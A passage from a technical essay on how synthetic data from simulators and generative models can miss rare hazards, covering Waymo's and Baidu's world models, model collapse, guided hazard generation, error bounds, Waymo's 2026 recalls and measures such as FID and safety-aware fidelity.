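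Waymo's examples include a tornado, a raging fire, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, an elephant, and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. The model produces both camera and lidar data, and engineers can control it in three ways:

- Driving actions change the car's route, for instance to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead where it yielded.
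- Scene layouts set the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- Text changes the weather or the time of day, or describes an entirely new scene.

The first kind of control has an advantage over editing a reconstructed recording, the approach CriticalScenes took. A reconstruction has gaps wherever the original cameras did not capture the scene, so its images break down when the car strays far from the recorded route. Waymo says its model fills in those gaps realistically. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

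Waymo argues that most companies train their simulation models only on their own driving data, while Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos. The broader data should help with rare events. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, and there is an 82% chance that they would not encounter an event that happens on average once per billion miles over that distance. People film and share unusual events, so a large video collection can contain thousands of elephants and floods even if Waymo's cars have never encountered either.

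The same selection makes video collections unreliable for estimating how often such events occur. They also contain hardly any lidar data. Waymo says that further training transferred the knowledge from video to its lidar, but the model has to infer an elephant's laser reflections from those of objects the fleet has recorded. The animal's shape may transfer well, but floodwater and airborne dust are harder because they scatter or deflect laser light in ways that ordinary video does not record.

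Waymo published demonstration clips but no measurements. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* also notes the lack of benchmark results and independent evaluations. The clips show that the model can produce convincing scenes, but not how often it fails, whether the lidar data are accurate, or whether a car trained on them drives more safely. Waymo could test the lidar by withholding all recordings of one hazard its fleet has encountered from training, generating that hazard with the model, and comparing the result with the recordings.

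Baidu, which runs driverless taxis in China and elsewhere, presents its own model, Apollo World, mainly as a way to test complete trips. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) reports the company's argument that replaying recordings is no longer enough, because recorded traffic cannot react when new software drives differently. Baidu says each new version otherwise needs over 700,000 km of road testing without a dangerous situation. Passing that test would show, with 95% confidence, only that such situations occur less often than about once every 234,000 km.

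A world model can validly replace road tests only if its simulated drivers react as real ones do, which is harder to judge from a clip than picture quality. Consistency also remains a problem in newer general models. Google released Genie 4 in October 2026, and *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Google acknowledges objects and visual details can still drift over time.

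### How generators lose rare cases

Suppose one of 1,000 recorded drives shows a child running into the road. The best possible generator that relies only on these recordings would reproduce each one equally often. If a developer draws 1,000 drives from it, there is about a 37% chance that none shows the child.

If the developer fits a second generator to those 1,000 drives, draws another 1,000 and continues in this way, the loss is permanent once it happens. The number of copies in each round approximately follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability *q* that the child has disappeared grows according to

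*q*(next round) = e^(*q* − 1)

This gives a 53% chance that the child is lost after two rounds, 73% after five and 84% after ten. The number of copies, averaged over many repetitions of the experiment, stays at one. In the 16% of cases where the child remains after ten rounds, the sample contains about six copies on average, so an average over many generators would not reveal the loss.

More examples make this loss much less likely. If 10 of 10,000 drives are of this kind, and 10,000 drives are sampled in each round, the probability of losing all drives of this kind within ten rounds is about 18%.

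Real generators also lose rare cases for reasons unrelated to sampling. Suppose 99% of recorded braking manoeuvres have a deceleration of about 2 m/s² and 1% are emergency stops at about 8 m/s², each group following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². Even with unlimited data, a developer who fits a single bell curve to all of them gets a mean of 2.06 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.78 m/s². The fitted curve puts roughly one in nine billion manoeuvres above 7 m/s², compared with about 1% in the data. It also puts 0.6% of manoeuvres between 4 and 6 m/s², where only about 1 in 30,000 real ones lie.

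A diffusion model uses a neural network, which is much more flexible than a single bell curve. But like a classifier, it trains on an average error, and rare events contribute little to that average, so training gives them little weight.

### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, gave the name "model collapse" to the gradual degradation of models trained on the output of earlier models. In early collapse, the models lose the improbable cases in the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, their output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

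The researchers attribute it to three sources of error: finite samples, models that are not flexible enough, and imperfect training. They prove that finite samples alone are enough to cause it. If each generation trains only on a fixed-size sample from the previous one, a distribution over discrete values eventually shrinks to a single value, even if every model fits its sample perfectly.

The researchers also tested a language model with 125 million parameters, which they trained further on Wikipedia articles. They used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process for several generations. The first model had a perplexity of 34, where higher perplexity means worse predictions of real text. Training on generated text without any of the original articles raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers kept a random 10%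 of the original data in each generation, the increase was minor. These models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the real data may not explain the whole difference.

The researchers generated text by searching for highly probable continuations. This made the loss of rare cases more likely, because such a search leaves out improbable text even if the model represents it correctly.

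In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that new data usually add to old data instead of replacing them. They trained successive generations of language models on short stories, diffusion models on the shapes of molecules, and a simpler type of image generator on photographs of faces. Test error rose in all three cases when each generation's output replaced the previous data. When they kept the original data and all the generated data, error stayed level or fell for stories, stayed roughly constant for molecules, and rose much more slowly for faces.

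A larger training set was not the only reason. The researchers also trained language models on purely synthetic sets that grew at the same rate, and these still got worse, though more slowly. Their analysis of linear models explains the difference. Every round adds some random error, and its effect depends on how the new data enter the training set:

- If the new data replace the old, each round adds the same amount, and the total after *n* rounds is proportional to *n*.
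- If the new data replace the old but the set grows, round *i* has *i* times as many examples, so it adds only 1/*i*.
- If all data accumulate, the new examples in round *i* make up 1/*i* of the set. Their error has a weight of 1/*i*, so it adds 1/*i*² to the squared error.

The table gives the total squared error from these sums, with the error of the first model set to 1.

| Training data | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
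|---|---|---|
| Replaced each round | 10 | 100 |
| Replaced by a growing synthetic set | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Accumulated with the original data | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The last sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds follow.

This result concerns average error, and the experiment with faces shows why that matters for rare cases. With accumulated data, the generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but the generator no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories, even though the original photographs, including those with glasses, remained in the training set. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention earlier work in which a different generator, trained on a much smaller dataset, deteriorated quickly despite accumulation.

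Later research examines how much real data developers need. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites error bounds under which the share of real data must not become negligible. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) addresses cases where nobody knows which examples are synthetic. Autonomous-driving companies can label their own simulations as synthetic, but may face this problem with videos from the web.

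A generator can also lose typical examples of a rare class even when it still produces many images counted as that class. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly retrained an image generator on small pictures of clothing and bags. They mixed real images with output from the previous generator and added noise to some of that output. After six rounds, a classifier still identified more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had caused the classifier to label images of other items as bags, and had turned typical bags into untypical ones.

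In one test, bags made up 20% of the real images, and Zhang and colleagues counted a run as a failure if typical bags fell below half their original share. More than 20% of runs failed when each training set of 128 images included 72 fresh real ones, and fewer than 20% failed when it included 112. The training sets were tiny and the noise was artificial, so these numbers do not carry over to driving. Still, a developer who counts generated pedestrians could miss a similar decline if the generator gradually replaces clear examples with ambiguous ones.

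Most developers of safety-critical systems train a generator once on real recordings and use its output once, so they face only the first round of loss. Later rounds matter if they keep retraining the generator on scenes it generated.

### Where new information can come from

A generator trained only on a fleet's recordings has no direct evidence of events missing from them. It can recombine what it learned from the recordings, but anything more has to come from another source, such as the outside data used to pretrain Waymo's model.

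An engineer who asks for a truck facing the wrong way also adds the information that this situation is possible and worth preparing for. The generator supplies the appearance, but the request has the same limits as a hand-written list of hazards.

Physical constraints supply some of the knowledge that a scientific model contains. Tyre grip limits an ordinary car's braking on a dry road to roughly 9 m/s², so a program can reject a generated scene in which a car brakes at 20 m/s². Some systems build such constraints into the generator. Zeng and Dong describe several that produce camera and lidar data from a shared three-dimensional representation, so that each object's position is consistent across both.

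Filtering removes bad scenes after generation, and its value depends on the information the filter uses. A human inspector or a physics check can add information that the generator lacked. A filter that only compares scenes with ordinary recordings may remove the rare cases. If 10% of generated scenes show genuine hazards, and the filter rejects 60% of those because they look unusual but only 5% of ordinary scenes, hazards fall to about 4.5% of the remaining scenes. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which filtering against local reference data disproportionately removed rare cases.

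### Guidance towards danger

Developers can also automatically steer a diffusion model towards hazards. Zeng and Dong discuss *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for generating the paths of several vehicles. At each denoising step, the method adjusts the paths to increase a danger score, within constraints meant to keep them plausible.

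Zeng and Dong object that the score is only a proxy for danger, so the method may produce scenes that are physically impossible or in which people behave implausibly. To see how, suppose guidance multiplies the probability of each scene by e^(*s* × danger), where *s* is the strength of the guidance. Ordinary scenes score 0 for danger. Realistic near-collisions make up 1 in 1,000 of the model's scenes and score 5, while impossible crashes make up 1 in a million and score 10.

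| Guidance strength | Ordinary scenes | Realistic near-collisions | Impossible crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 85.4% | 12.7% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 4.3% | 95.5% |

Moderate guidance makes near-collisions over a hundred times more common. Doubling the guidance fills the dataset with the generator's mistakes, because errors that are negligible in ordinary use can have the highest scores. Constraints help to the extent that they exclude these errors.

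Zeng and Dong also warn that guidance may concentrate on a narrow set of hazards, so that a car performs better in the generated scenes without becoming safer on the road. They recommend checking generated scenes in a simulator and measuring their effect on collisions and near misses in closed-loop tests. They note that the field still lacks standard ways to measure how well generated data cover rare hazards.

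### Generated images of under-represented patients

In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on tissue slides, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. They then generated images of under-represented conditions and groups of patients, and added them to the real training images. The resulting classifiers were more robust for all three types of image. Diagnosis also became more accurate within under-represented groups, especially on data that differed from the training data.

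The approach relies on combining what the generator has learned from different patients. If a dataset has many pictures of a rash on light skin and many of healthy dark skin, a diffusion model can generate the rash on dark skin. This has the same weakness as predicting rainy nights from rainy days and dry nights. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so a generator that learned the rash mainly as redness may draw it wrongly, and the classifier would learn the error. Checking for this error would require a few real images of the rash on dark skin.

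More generated images do not always bring more accuracy. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, explain that image generators still leave artefacts, and that a classifier can learn to rely on these instead of the object. Their remedy, which they tested on non-medical tasks, uses the fact that the developer can tell which parts of an image the generator changed:

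1. A generator changes the background of a real photograph but leaves the labelled object alone.
2. A program compares the two versions and marks the pixels that changed.
3. During training, a penalty discourages the classifier from relying on the marked pixels. It is the sum of the squared gradients of the class score with respect to those pixels, so it is zero only if small changes to them do not affect the score.

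The penalty works when the generator produces the background. If the generator produces the hazard itself, such as a tumour or a child in the road, the classifier has to use the generated pixels, and the penalty cannot separate the hazard from the artefacts within it.

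## Why synthetic data are limited by their generator

Simulators, scientific models and generative models can all produce situations that no fleet has recorded. Van Breugel and van der Schaar, two machine learning researchers, nonetheless warn in *Beyond Privacy* (2023) that training or testing on synthetic data is only as reliable as the data themselves. They have in mind generators fitted to recordings, but the argument behind the warning applies to simulators too. It has three premises:

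1. A trained model depends only on its training data and on assumptions built into the learning algorithm, such as a preference for simple solutions.
2. Synthetic data contain only what the generator encodes: its equations, its fitted parameters and the settings an engineer chose.
3. The generator omits or distorts some real situations.

Training on synthetic data therefore cannot by itself ensure correct behaviour in those situations. The model may still behave correctly if its built-in assumptions happen to fit them, but the data give no grounds for relying on that.

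The world shapes the generator, the generator produces the data, and the data shape the model. The data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, implies that no step in such a chain can add information about the world. A million more scenes from the same simulator therefore give a model more information about the simulator, but none about real roads that the simulator doesn't already encode.

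Whether a generator leaves anything out depends on the task. A program can use the rules of chess to generate every legal position, but nobody has a complete set of rules for what can happen on a city street.

### How far simulated and real error can differ

Let *P* be the real distribution over inputs and their correct labels, and *Q* the synthetic one. The loss for each case is between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk *R* of a model *h* is its average loss. The total variation distance, TV(*P*, *Q*), is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any one set of cases. For every model,

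|*R*_P(*h*) − *R*_Q(*h*)| ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*)

This limit holds because the difference in risk is the sum of (*P* − *Q*) × loss over all cases. No loss exceeds 1, so cases more common in reality contribute at most the sum of their *P* − *Q*. That sum is the total variation distance. Cases more common in the synthetic data can only reduce the total. Swapping *P* and *Q* gives the limit in the other direction.

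The table compares two imaginary simulators, neither of which can produce a flooded road. Assume that their dry and wet roads are otherwise accurate.

| Situation | Real driving | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 90.00% | 70% | 90.01% |
| Wet road | 9.99% | 30% | 9.99% |
| Flooded road | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| Total variation distance from real driving | | 20.01% | 0.01% |

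A model that makes no errors in simulator B has a real error rate of at most 0.01%, but it may still drive into every flood. Simulator A is 2,000 times further from reality by this measure, almost entirely because it shows more wet roads, which may help training. The distance limits the average error but is a poor guide to which simulator is safer.

Developers also cannot measure total variation distance reliably from samples, which is one reason Ben-David and colleagues rejected it for their bound. It is useless on raw pixels because rendered and real images almost never coincide, so the distance is close to 1.

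### Two worlds with the same training data

The bound shows how much worse a model can do in reality than in simulation. A different argument gives a lower limit on the error of any learning algorithm.

Suppose a situation, such as water across a fast road, occurs with probability *p* in real driving but never in the generator's output. The car must either stop or continue. Imagine two worlds that differ only in which action is correct in this situation.

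1. The generator never produces the situation, so it gives the same training data in both worlds.
2. The learning algorithm therefore produces the same model in both. If it makes random choices, each possible model is equally probable in both.
3. Whatever the model answers for a given image of the water, it is wrong in exactly one of the two worlds.
4. Its error rates in the two worlds therefore sum to at least *p*, so in one of them the error rate is at least *p*/2.

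This situation adds *p*/2 to the error of a model that tosses a coin in either world, while a model that always stops gets no error from it in the first world and *p* in the second. With *k* possible answers and *k* worlds, the same reasoning gives a minimum worst-case error of *p*(1 − 1/*k*).

An error rate of *p*/2 is tiny when the hazard is rare, but it means failing in half of all encounters with that hazard. If one trip in 100,000 involves the water and a fleet makes 500,000 trips a week, the fleet encounters the water about five times a week. In one of the two worlds, it gets at least 2.5 of those encounters wrong on average.

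A generator that rarely produces the situation is little better than one that never does. If each training example shows the situation with probability *q*, the probability that none of *n* examples shows it is (1 − *q*)^*n*, and the minimum becomes (1 − *q*)^*n* × *p*/2. If *q* is one in ten million and *n* is one million, the minimum is still about 90% of *p*/2.

Misrepresenting a hazard can be worse than omitting it. Suppose the generator produces the water but labels it "continue" in both worlds. A model that fits those labels well is wrong almost every time in the world where the car should stop, so its error is close to *p* instead of *p*/2. A simulator makes this kind of mistake if it treats a car as rigid and therefore labels every sharp swerve as safe from tipping.

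The proof does not show that a model will fail in the actual world, and it holds only if both worlds are consistent with everything the developer knows and builds into the system. Any knowledge that rules out one of the worlds removes the minimum error, so the strength of the argument depends on where such knowledge could come from.

### Unrealistic images that still help

Domain randomization seems to contradict the claim that synthetic data have to be representative, because the networks that Tobin and colleagues trained on images unlike any photograph could still locate real objects. The total variation distance between those images and real ones was close to 1, so the bound did not rule out complete failure, but the actual difference in error can be much smaller than the bound allows.

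The simulated scenes correctly reproduced what determined the answer, which was where an object at a given position on the table appears in the camera image. Random textures kept the networks from relying on anything else. Networks trained on scenes without other objects did much worse on cluttered real scenes. The generator must therefore correctly represent how the answer depends on the scene, including anything that can interfere, such as other objects, but the training data need not look real.

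Randomization also reduces the content gap, because it produces combinations that nobody planned. However, the simulator's rules still determine the label for each scene, and those rules may be wrong for an unusual combination. If the simulator has no setting for standing water, generating more scenes will not produce a flood.

### Physics beyond the recordings

A scientific model can be right about situations that nobody has recorded. DNV's simulation of golf on the Moon is an example, since the equation for the ball's flight holds there too. Of the two worlds, the laws of motion rule out the one where the ball lands somewhere else. The generator limits what a model can learn from synthetic data, but a generator built on sound physics can encode far more than the recordings contain.

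An engineer can label some floods by calculation, without testing a car in them. A car floats when it displaces its own weight in water. If it weighs 2,000 kg and has a flat, watertight underside of 8 m², it floats when the water rises 2,000/(1,000 × 8) = 0.25 metres above the underside. The engineer can therefore label deeper water "stop".

But the calculation requires the water's depth, and a camera records the surface of muddy water, not the road beneath it. Buoyancy also can't be used to work out how often fast roads flood, or whether the driver ahead will turn round or push on. Physics can therefore fill a content gap where it determines the outcome, but not where people's behaviour or the frequency of events matters.

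A simulated outcome is right only if the simulator's equations include every process that affects it. A simulator that assumes an intact road will label shallow water "continue" even if the water has washed away the road surface. Nobody will have taken measurements that could reveal this error, because nobody thought of the missing road.

### Real recordings without labels

Most developers do not rely on synthetic data alone. In the experiments by Englert and colleagues, unlabelled photographs supplied information about real streets that images from a video game lacked. This does not contradict the argument's premises, because the model no longer learns only from the generator. But the argument matters less in practice for appearance, where recordings of ordinary traffic can help with rare objects too.

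Unlabelled recordings do not remove the minimum error in the two-world argument. The worlds contain the same scenes and differ only in the correct answers, so the recordings are identical in both. Any learner still has an error of at least *p*/2 in one of the worlds, even with unlimited recordings that include thousands of floods. A recording can show which answer is correct if it includes the car ahead stalling in the water, but then the outcome serves as a label.

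Unlabelled recordings help with the content gap mainly by revealing situations that the simulation lacks. A developer can search them for scenes unlike any in the simulation and ask a person to label those scenes. The car can also have a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar to process reliably. The two-world argument assumes that the car must either stop or continue, so it does not cover a car that can also call for help.

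Engineers test a novelty detector by withholding some known kinds of object from training and measuring how many of those objects it flags. The National Academies point out that the result is valid only if the withheld objects are representative of future novelties, and that nobody can test this assumption before the system is in use. For example, a detector that flags every withheld animal may still miss a flooded road.

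### Learning from similar cases

Machine learning works by generalizing, so other training data can help a model handle the missing situation. The two-world argument does not account for this. A car that has learned to brake for cows and horses will probably brake for an elephant. This relies on what the National Academies call smoothness, the assumption that a model responds sensibly to inputs between its training examples.

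Smoothness reduces the minimum worst-case error, but it helps less the farther the new case is from the data. Suppose the simulated water is never deeper than 10 cm, the highest safe speed at 10 cm is 40 km/h, and this speed changes by at most 3 km/h for each further centimetre. At 15 cm, the highest safe speed could be anywhere from 25 to 55 km/h, so any single estimate has a worst-case error of at least 15 km/h. If the developer also knows that this speed never rises with depth, the range narrows to 25–40 km/h and the minimum worst-case error falls to 7.5 km/h. At 20 cm, even with that knowledge, the range is 10–40 km/h and the minimum worst-case error is 15 km/h.

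The assumption that the safe speed falls gradually with water depth may be false. At the depth where a car begins to float, no speed is safe, so the safe speed can drop to zero within a few centimetres. A model that extends the gradual trend from shallow water would then overestimate the safe speed where the danger is greatest.

In Sun and colleagues' weather experiment, training on weak cyclones alone did not prepare the model for the strongest ones, but strong cyclones from another ocean helped. Similar intensity was evidently more useful than similar location, though a developer has to know in advance which similarities matter.

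Synthetic data are hardest to check for events that nobody thought to model. If the developers of a self-driving car anticipate floods, they can calculate the car's buoyancy, look for recordings and check how deep the simulated water is. If they have not imagined an event, they cannot request the scene, write a test or judge how close the nearest training example is. The car may still respond correctly, but they have no specific evidence that it will.

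General caution offers some protection. If a vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies suggest that the car slow down and approach until it can, and give a wide margin to anything unfamiliar that might move. This works only if the system has low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Engineers need comparatively little data to adjust a model's confidence to match its accuracy, but the data must closely resemble the conditions in which the system is used, so a model adjusted on simulated scenes may be confidently wrong on real ones.

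### When training and testing share a simulator

Developers often test a model on new scenes from the simulator that produced its training data. This can show whether the model has memorized its training scenes, but it cannot expose errors in the simulator itself. For example, if the simulator lets a car swerve at any speed without tipping over, a model trained in it can learn to swerve hard at speeds that would tip a real car, and the test will wrongly count those swerves as safe.

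More simulated testing cannot reveal failures in situations the simulator omits. Suppose a model completes three million simulated trips without a failure. With 95% confidence, its failure rate in the simulator is below one per million trips. If the simulator is accurate except that it omits a situation met on 100 real trips per million, the model might fail on all of those trips, so at the same confidence its real failure rate could be as high as 101 per million. Ten times as many simulated trips would lower this bound only to 100.1.

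Training can also make a simulator's errors more harmful than their frequency suggests. The algorithm searches for actions that score well, and some actions score well only because the simulator is wrong. Choosing the model with the best simulated score can have the same effect, as it would have in the block-turning experiment by Akkaya and colleagues.

A second simulator helps to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's. If each independently omits 10% of hazards, only 1% of hazards are missing from both. But simulators based on the same accident reports and recordings tend to omit the same hazards. If the second omits 60% of the hazards that the first omits, 6% of all hazards are missing from both.

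The National Academies recommend that a separate team collect the verification data. They also suggest having several teams write the data requirements independently, and they treat close agreement among the teams' versions as a sign that the requirements are valid. Agreement is weaker evidence about hazards that every team overlooked, because the lists also match when they all omit the same hazard.

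Engineers can vary an assumption they know is doubtful. If a car crashes once per million simulated trips when other drivers take one second to react, but once per 50,000 when they take a second and a half, engineers should report that range. Van Breugel and van der Schaar likewise want the final analysis to reflect errors in a generator's assumptions. They also say imperfect synthetic data can help developers find situations where a model might fail and decide which expensive real data to collect. Engineers have a reason to check a simulated crash on a test track, but not a simulated success.

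### Waymo's recalls of 2026

In February 2026, Waymo published a clip of a flooded street generated by its world model. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be impassable and slowed down, but drove on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. Waymo introduced weather-related restrictions and changed the cars' maps the same day. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles, and was still developing a permanent remedy when it submitted this version of the report in May.

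In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter freeway construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to the filing, the cars failed to recognize the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

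The recalls do not reveal what Waymo's simulations had covered. Both filings leave the field for the cause blank, and neither mentions simulation or training data. For the flooded road, several explanations fit the public facts:

- The simulations contained no floods on fast roads.
- They contained such floods but wrongly treated the water as passable.
- They were accurate, but the system gave too much weight to the danger of stopping on a fast road.
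- A hand-written rule made the decision, so training data had little to do with it.

Only the first two would be examples of a generator's limits. The car detected the water, so an inability to recognize floods does not fully explain what happened, and the February clip does not show that Waymo had trained its cars to respond to floods.

The construction zones may be an example of a missing combination. If the simulations had shown closed lanes and other freeway hazards only separately, a model could have learned to handle each and still have chosen wrongly between them when they occurred together. The filing's wording is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it. Construction zones are a poor example of an event nobody thought to model, since every driver knows them.

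Twelve of the 13 construction-zone events described in the filing happened on two days. Cars that run the same software can make the same mistake at the same closure, so their trips are not independent trials. The evidence is overstated by any calculation that treats them as independent, such as the rule that 3*N* trips without failure show a failure rate below 1 in *N*.

A system can perform well on average and still have such failures. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) cites the company's own data from 170 million driverless miles, according to which its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. Waymo was making over half a million trips a week, so a situation that arises on one trip in a million would occur about every two weeks.

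By 29 June, every Waymo vehicle capable of driverless operation had new software for construction zones. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco on 5 November, and that the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California then barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters caused no collisions or injuries. It halted freeway driving across the United States and filed a further recall over closed lanes, for which it did not yet have a remedy (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

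The June update had therefore not solved the problem, and whatever tests Waymo ran on it had not revealed this. The June filing does not describe those tests. To find out whether simulation caused the failure, an investigator would need the simulated closures Waymo used, the action that counted as correct in each, and a comparison with the closures on real roads.

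## Measuring how representative synthetic data are

An investigator who compares simulated road closures with real ones has to decide which properties to compare. Three of them matter, and a dataset can have one without the others:

- realism, the degree to which each synthetic example resembles something that could occur in the target domain;
- coverage, the share of the target domain's situations that the synthetic data include;
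- usefulness, the improvement on real data when a model trains on the synthetic data.

Suppose a developer is building a pedestrian detector, and one real pedestrian in 1,000 is lying in the road. The table compares three possible datasets.

| Synthetic dataset | Realism | Coverage | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic streets where everyone is upright | High | Nobody lying in the road | May help with ordinary pedestrians |
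| Random colours and textures, people in every posture | Low | High | Can be high, as with Tobin and colleagues' objects |
| Exact copies of recordings the developer already has | Perfect | Same as the recordings | None |

Coverage also depends on the unit of counting. The photorealistic dataset covers 99.9% of encounters with pedestrians, but only one of the two postures.

### Distances between feature distributions

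The usual measure of realism for generated images is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network pretrained on ImageNet turns each image into 2,048 features. The tester computes the mean *m* and the covariance matrix *C* of these features for the real images (r) and the synthetic ones (s), then combines them:

FID = ‖*m*ᵣ − *m*ₛ‖² + trace(*C*ᵣ + *C*ₛ − 2(*C*ᵣ*C*ₛ)^½)

For a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Lower values are better. Like CORAL, FID does not measure any difference that leaves the means and covariances unchanged.

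It also gives rare cases very little weight. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in ordinary scenes. In scenes with a particular hazard, which make up 1 in 1,000 real scenes, its mean is 5.

| Synthetic dataset | FID |
|---|---|
| No hazards, otherwise perfect | 0.0002 |
| Hazards at their real rate, but a slight colour shift raises the feature by 0.1 everywhere | 0.01 |
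| Hazards in 10% of scenes, otherwise perfect | 0.87 |

FID gives the best score to the dataset without hazards and the worst score to the one a safety engineer would probably choose. A tester could compute FID on hazard images alone, but FID requires estimating how 2,048 features vary together, which takes thousands of real hazard images.

The Fréchet video distance is a similar measure for generated video. Zeng and Dong class both as open-loop measures and warn that good open-loop scores often fail to predict safe driving in closed-loop tests. They cite driving models with comparable path errors whose success rates in complex city scenarios ranged from 20% to 100%. To show this mismatch, they propose subtracting a closed-loop safety score from an open-loop fidelity score. A large positive difference means the predictions look good but the driving is unsafe. This difference depends on how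 the tester converts fidelity to a scale from 0 to 1, so it is mainly useful for comparing models with the same conversion.

### A classifier that separates real from synthetic

A tester can also measure how accurately a domain classifier separates equal numbers of real and synthetic images. The same kind of classifier estimates the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. The classifier can detect differences that FID ignores because it can use any pattern it can learn.

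A classifier trained to distinguish synthetic from real images may achieve high accuracy by detecting harmless differences, such as the random colours in Tobin and colleagues' scenes. If the classifier instead receives a description of each scene, such as the positions and speeds of road users, rendering faults cannot affect the result, and high accuracy suggests a content gap.

Low accuracy in distinguishing real from synthetic images is only weak evidence that the synthetic data cover rare cases. If a synthetic dataset omits a hazard that appears in 1 in 1,000 real images but otherwise matches the real data perfectly, the best possible classifier is right 50.05% of the time. Measuring accuracy to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 3.8 million test images. Inspecting individual images is more productive, because the ones the classifier most confidently labels real may show situations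 that the simulator lacks.

### Training on synthetic data and testing on real data

The most direct way to measure the usefulness of synthetic data is to train one copy of a model on them and another on real data, then compare how well the two perform on real-world test data. Chigot and colleagues made this comparison for runways. The result also depends on the model and the training method, so a dataset that helps one detector may not help another.

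The score can measure how well a detector finds hazards only if the test set contains enough real ones. If it contains none, a dataset can get a perfect score even if the model learns nothing about hazards from it. If it contains ten and the detector finds them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To show that the miss rate is below 1% at the same confidence, the detector must find about 300 real hazards without a miss.

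A dataset that is good for training can be bad for testing. A detector may learn what people look like from images of clear, well-lit pedestrians, but testing it on the same images would overestimate how many people it finds on a dark street.

### Coverage of listed scenarios

Testers can measure coverage by listing the scenarios in the operational design domain and counting how many of them the dataset contains. Unlike FID or a classifier, this method gives rare and common scenarios equal weight. But a scenario counts as covered even if the simulator simulates it inaccurately. A single scene with 10 cm of water would count as covering flooded roads, although a car's model would learn nothing from it about water deep enough for the car to float.

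The list of scenarios may also be incomplete. To estimate how much it omits, a tester can take recordings of hazards that the list's writers did not use and count the hazards that fit no scenario. If 300 randomly chosen hazards all fit, the list omits less than about 1% of hazards, at 95% confidence.

When no fresh recordings are available, the Good–Turing method uses the existing ones to estimate the chance that the next hazard is of a new kind. The tester sorts the recorded hazards into kinds, then divides the number of kinds that occur only once by the total number of hazards. If 40 kinds occur only once among 1,000 recorded hazards, the chance is about 4%. The estimate depends on how finely the tester sorts the hazards, and it assumes that future hazards come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

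### Safety-aware fidelity

All these measures compare whole datasets. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, instead compare each synthetic image with a real image of the same scene. They define four kinds of fidelity, each with its own criterion:

- Input fidelity requires nearly the same pixel values.
- Latent-feature fidelity requires nearly the same features inside the network under test.
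- Output fidelity requires nearly the same output from that network.
- Safety-aware fidelity requires the same output only for the parts of the scene that matter for safety.

A network can produce different outputs for two images with nearly identical pixels, as adversarial inputs show. Cheng and colleagues therefore dispute the idea that a photorealistic image is as good as a real one.

Their example is an automatic braking system facing one nearby car and one distant car in the rain. If the detector misses both cars in the real image but only the distant one in the synthetic copy, the copy lacks safety-aware fidelity, because a test on it would not reveal the dangerous failure to detect the nearby car. If the detector misses the nearby car in both images, the copy is faithful even though the system fails, because the simulated test reveals a real problem. It does not matter if the results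 differ only for the distant car.

The formal definition is weaker than this example suggests, because it requires only that the model's output on a synthetic image match its output on at least one real image with the same description. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 1 of 100 real photographs of such a scene, a synthetic copy meets the definition whether or not the detector finds the pedestrian in it.

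Cheng and colleagues made three synthetic copies of each of 90 photographs from KITTI, a driving dataset, and paired each copy with its original. One copy imitated the style of the CARLA simulator. A diffusion model generated the other two, one from the photograph's outlines and one from its depth map. The researchers ran three object detectors on all the images, treated large objects as relevant to safety, and counted those that a detector found in only one image of a pair.

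They then adjusted the copies' contrast, brightness and sharpness, using five settings for each. The table gives the number of inconsistent detections across the 90 pairs for the best and worst combinations of settings.

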